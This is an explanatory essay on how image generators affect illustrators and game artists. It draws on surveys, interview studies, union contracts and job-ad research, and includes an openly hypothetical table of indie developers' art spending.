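Clients for general illustration, such as logos, book covers and advertisements, often need only a single picture. Steam capsules, promotional posters and most concept art are similar. But a game's characters have to match each other, and animation and 3D models place further demands that generators still meet less well.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* suggests that this difference matters. It follows the majority of artists on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After a popular image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer pictures, but comic artists were less affected. The study attributes the smaller effect on comic artists to their need for a consistent style across panels. The forty portraits for the inn mystery need the same kind of consistency. But uploads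 aren't paid jobs, and this protection has probably weakened because generators have become much better at keeping a character consistent.

Players also object to generated art, which gives game studios a reason to avoid it that a company ordering a leaflet doesn't have. That should make the loss of work smaller in games than in general illustration. But the Upwork and job-post studies end by July 2023, when the tools were far worse, which should make the loss larger now. These differences would shift the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good basis for applying the 17% to game art in 2026.

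*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) has newer figures but a less reliable sample. The researchers surveyed 378 professional visual artists of all kinds between October 2025 and January 2026, after checking portfolios or similar evidence for most of them. Of these, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. But the researchers recruited most respondents through artists' social networks and told them the survey was about effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with bad experiences. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI. Even in this group, 43% saw no effect on their income.

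Layoffs make all of these figures harder to interpret. In GDC's survey, 48% of the people who had lost a job in the past two years had not found another. Some of the artists among them presumably look for commissions in the meantime, which pushes prices down for other freelancers. Those freelancers may then blame image generators for the whole drop.

### From drawing to correcting

Many artists keep their jobs but do different work, which can reduce their pay. Amber Yu, for example, has been offered corrections at a tenth of the price of a poster. One of her posters once took her a week, so if a correction takes more than half a working day, she earns less per hour than before. She would also need ten corrections to replace the income from one poster.

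An artist at a leading game company in Guangdong told Rest of World that people there used to draw one character or scene a day, but with AI they could make 40 for their bosses to choose from. Her colleagues were afraid of layoffs and stayed late to produce more, so the tools made them "more productive but also more exhausted".

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on yearly interviews with 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 of them professionals, from 2021 to 2025. In 2022 most of the painters dismissed generated pictures as worthless. By 2024 many professionals were using them for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches to show to clients, often because their colleagues did. By 2025, five reported lower pay, fewer job openings or unemployment.

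A concept artist who was among the fastest in her company used to finish one drawing a week. With AI she made at least three a day in 2025, for about the same pay. If she works five days a week, that is 15 drawings instead of one, so she earns about 93% less for each. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a later paper on the same group, adds that her clients now ask for more options and more rounds of changes because they know she is fast.

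The same paper quotes a former game artist who had earned about 7,000 yuan a month at a large company. In 2022 he thought AI couldn't do his studio's work. By 2025 he had left, and he said employers were offering people still in the industry half his old salary and expecting them to use AI to make up the difference.

The two papers give different wordings for the same interviews, and the first lists the former game artist as having dropped out after 2022, although it quotes him from 2025. The numbers are best treated as approximate. In the yearly questionnaires, professionals also worried less than hobbyists about falling demand. That comparison included only five professionals, all of whom had kept the same status throughout, so it left out anyone who had lost their livelihood.

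Working faster usually helps a freelancer who charges by the picture, but only until clients learn how long the work takes. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, concludes that once clients use the same tools, they base the price on the shorter time. This fits the Chinese concept artist's experience and suggests that learning to use a generator may protect illustrators' incomes for less time than they hope.

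Some artists refuse to use image generators but still have to deal with the results. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 88% of respondents never used the generators for work, but 45% came across generated pictures in their work every day. A 3D artist described clients who sent generated images as a starting point. A third of respondents had shorter deadlines than before, though 65% saw no change. A few had benefited, including an illustrator who said generated art had brought more customers to people who work by hand.

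Artists in the Chinese study also decide which parts of the work to do themselves. One uses AI to help with backgrounds and layout but always draws the character's face, because otherwise it feels like "approving someone else's work". Freelancers can make that choice only if their clients pay for the extra hours.

### What union contracts say

Union contracts on generative AI in games mostly protect workers other than artists. The agreement that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached with game companies in 2025 requires a performer's consent before a company makes a digital replica of them. The agreement covers voices and movement, not illustration. In 2023, ZeniMax Workers United, a union of about 300 quality testers at Microsoft, agreed terms that require the company to tell the union when AI may affect its members' work and to bargain about it on request.

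The closest model for game artists comes from film and television. The Animation Guild, which represents animation artists in Hollywood, approved a contract in 2024 that requires studios to give notice and consult when they want artists to use generative AI, but doesn't ban the tools. Terms like these give artists time to object and a chance to negotiate about training or workload, but the employer can still go ahead.

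Few artists are covered by union contracts. In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38% of respondents worked in an industry with organised labour, and only 12% were union members. American freelancers can also break competition law by agreeing on minimum prices, because the law treats each of them as a separate business. The unions behind the European manifesto want regulation as well as contracts, which makes sense when contracts cover so few artists.

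A freelancer can ask for a clause that forbids the client to train a model on their pictures. Guo and Wen heard of artists who resigned because they didn't want their work used for training, but the companies often kept using the pictures those artists had already made. An artist who wants to prevent that has to agree on terms with the client before delivering the work. A small studio loses little by accepting such a clause, unless it plans to generate art in the same style for a sequel.

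### Whether studios still hire beginners

A studio can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off, so the effect appears only in job advertisements and in the experience of job seekers. In GDC's small survey of students, 74% worried about their prospects in games. They mentioned a lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and AI. Of 105 teachers, 87% said the state of the economy and the industry had made it harder for their students to find jobs, or that they expected it to. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from that of the downturn.

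No one seems to have published a count of vacancies for junior game artists. The best comparison is with programmers. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied nearly all online job advertisements in the United States in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*. They found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT came out. Mechanical engineering had no such fall, so a general slump in junior hiring is a less likely explanation. Employers mostly kept the same job titles and asked for more experience.

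Something similar could happen in art. Juniors often draw icons, props and minor variations of other people's designs, which are among the easiest things to generate. Studios will want experienced people for the remaining work of choosing and correcting images. But art directors can't test a picture the way programmers test code, and many players object to generated art, so the 14–15% figure shouldn't be applied to artists.

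Independent studios affect new artists mainly through commissions. An artist without a portfolio is unlikely to get a job at a large company, but might sell a $65 portrait to a solo developer and get a credit in a released game. If developers generate those portraits with AI, new artists lose the money and some of their first clients.

### Whether independent studios replace anyone

Independent developers often say that their use of AI replaces no one. They usually haven't dismissed an artist, because most never employed one, but the claim is sometimes false for commissioned work. Xiao Di, an independent developer in China, told Rest of World in 2023 that developers like him used to outsource illustration to art studios and now saved money by generating characters and backgrounds.

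The claim can also be true of most developers but wrong about the group as a whole. For example, 100 developers might each generate the art for a game like the inn mystery. The numbers of developers below are invented.

| Without a generator, they would have | Developers | Income artists lose |
|---|---|---|
| Given up or made simple art themselves | 80 | $0 |
| Bought $100 of asset packs | 15 | $1,500 |
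| Commissioned everything for $7,000 | 5 | $35,000 |

In this example, 80 developers took no work from anyone, but artists still lose $36,500, nearly all of it because of five developers. The loss depends mostly on how many developers had money for art.

Small studios are most likely to displace a freelancer when they use AI for store art, because many developers who make everything else themselves pay an illustrator for the capsule image. About a quarter of this year's AI disclosures mention store pages or marketing. At that rate, around 700 of the games released in November used AI for this purpose. Some probably used it for translations or slogans, and many of the developers would never have spent $500 on a picture. But even if only one in ten would have, illustrators lost about 70 commissions that month.

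Demand for human-made art may be growing at the same time. The number of Steam releases without an AI disclosure has also grown, and some of their developers surely hired artists. A developer who could not have made a game without AI-written code may hire an illustrator for it. Generated drafts can also lead to a job for an artist, as they did with *The Roottrees are Dead*. Without figures on what developers spend, it is impossible to say whether the new commissions make up for the lost ones.

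An individual developer can check the claim more easily than a researcher can. A developer who had no art budget and used free assets in earlier games has probably replaced no one. But if they paid an illustrator for the last game's capsule and generated the next one, they have replaced that illustrator, even if the illustrator had only done one job for them.
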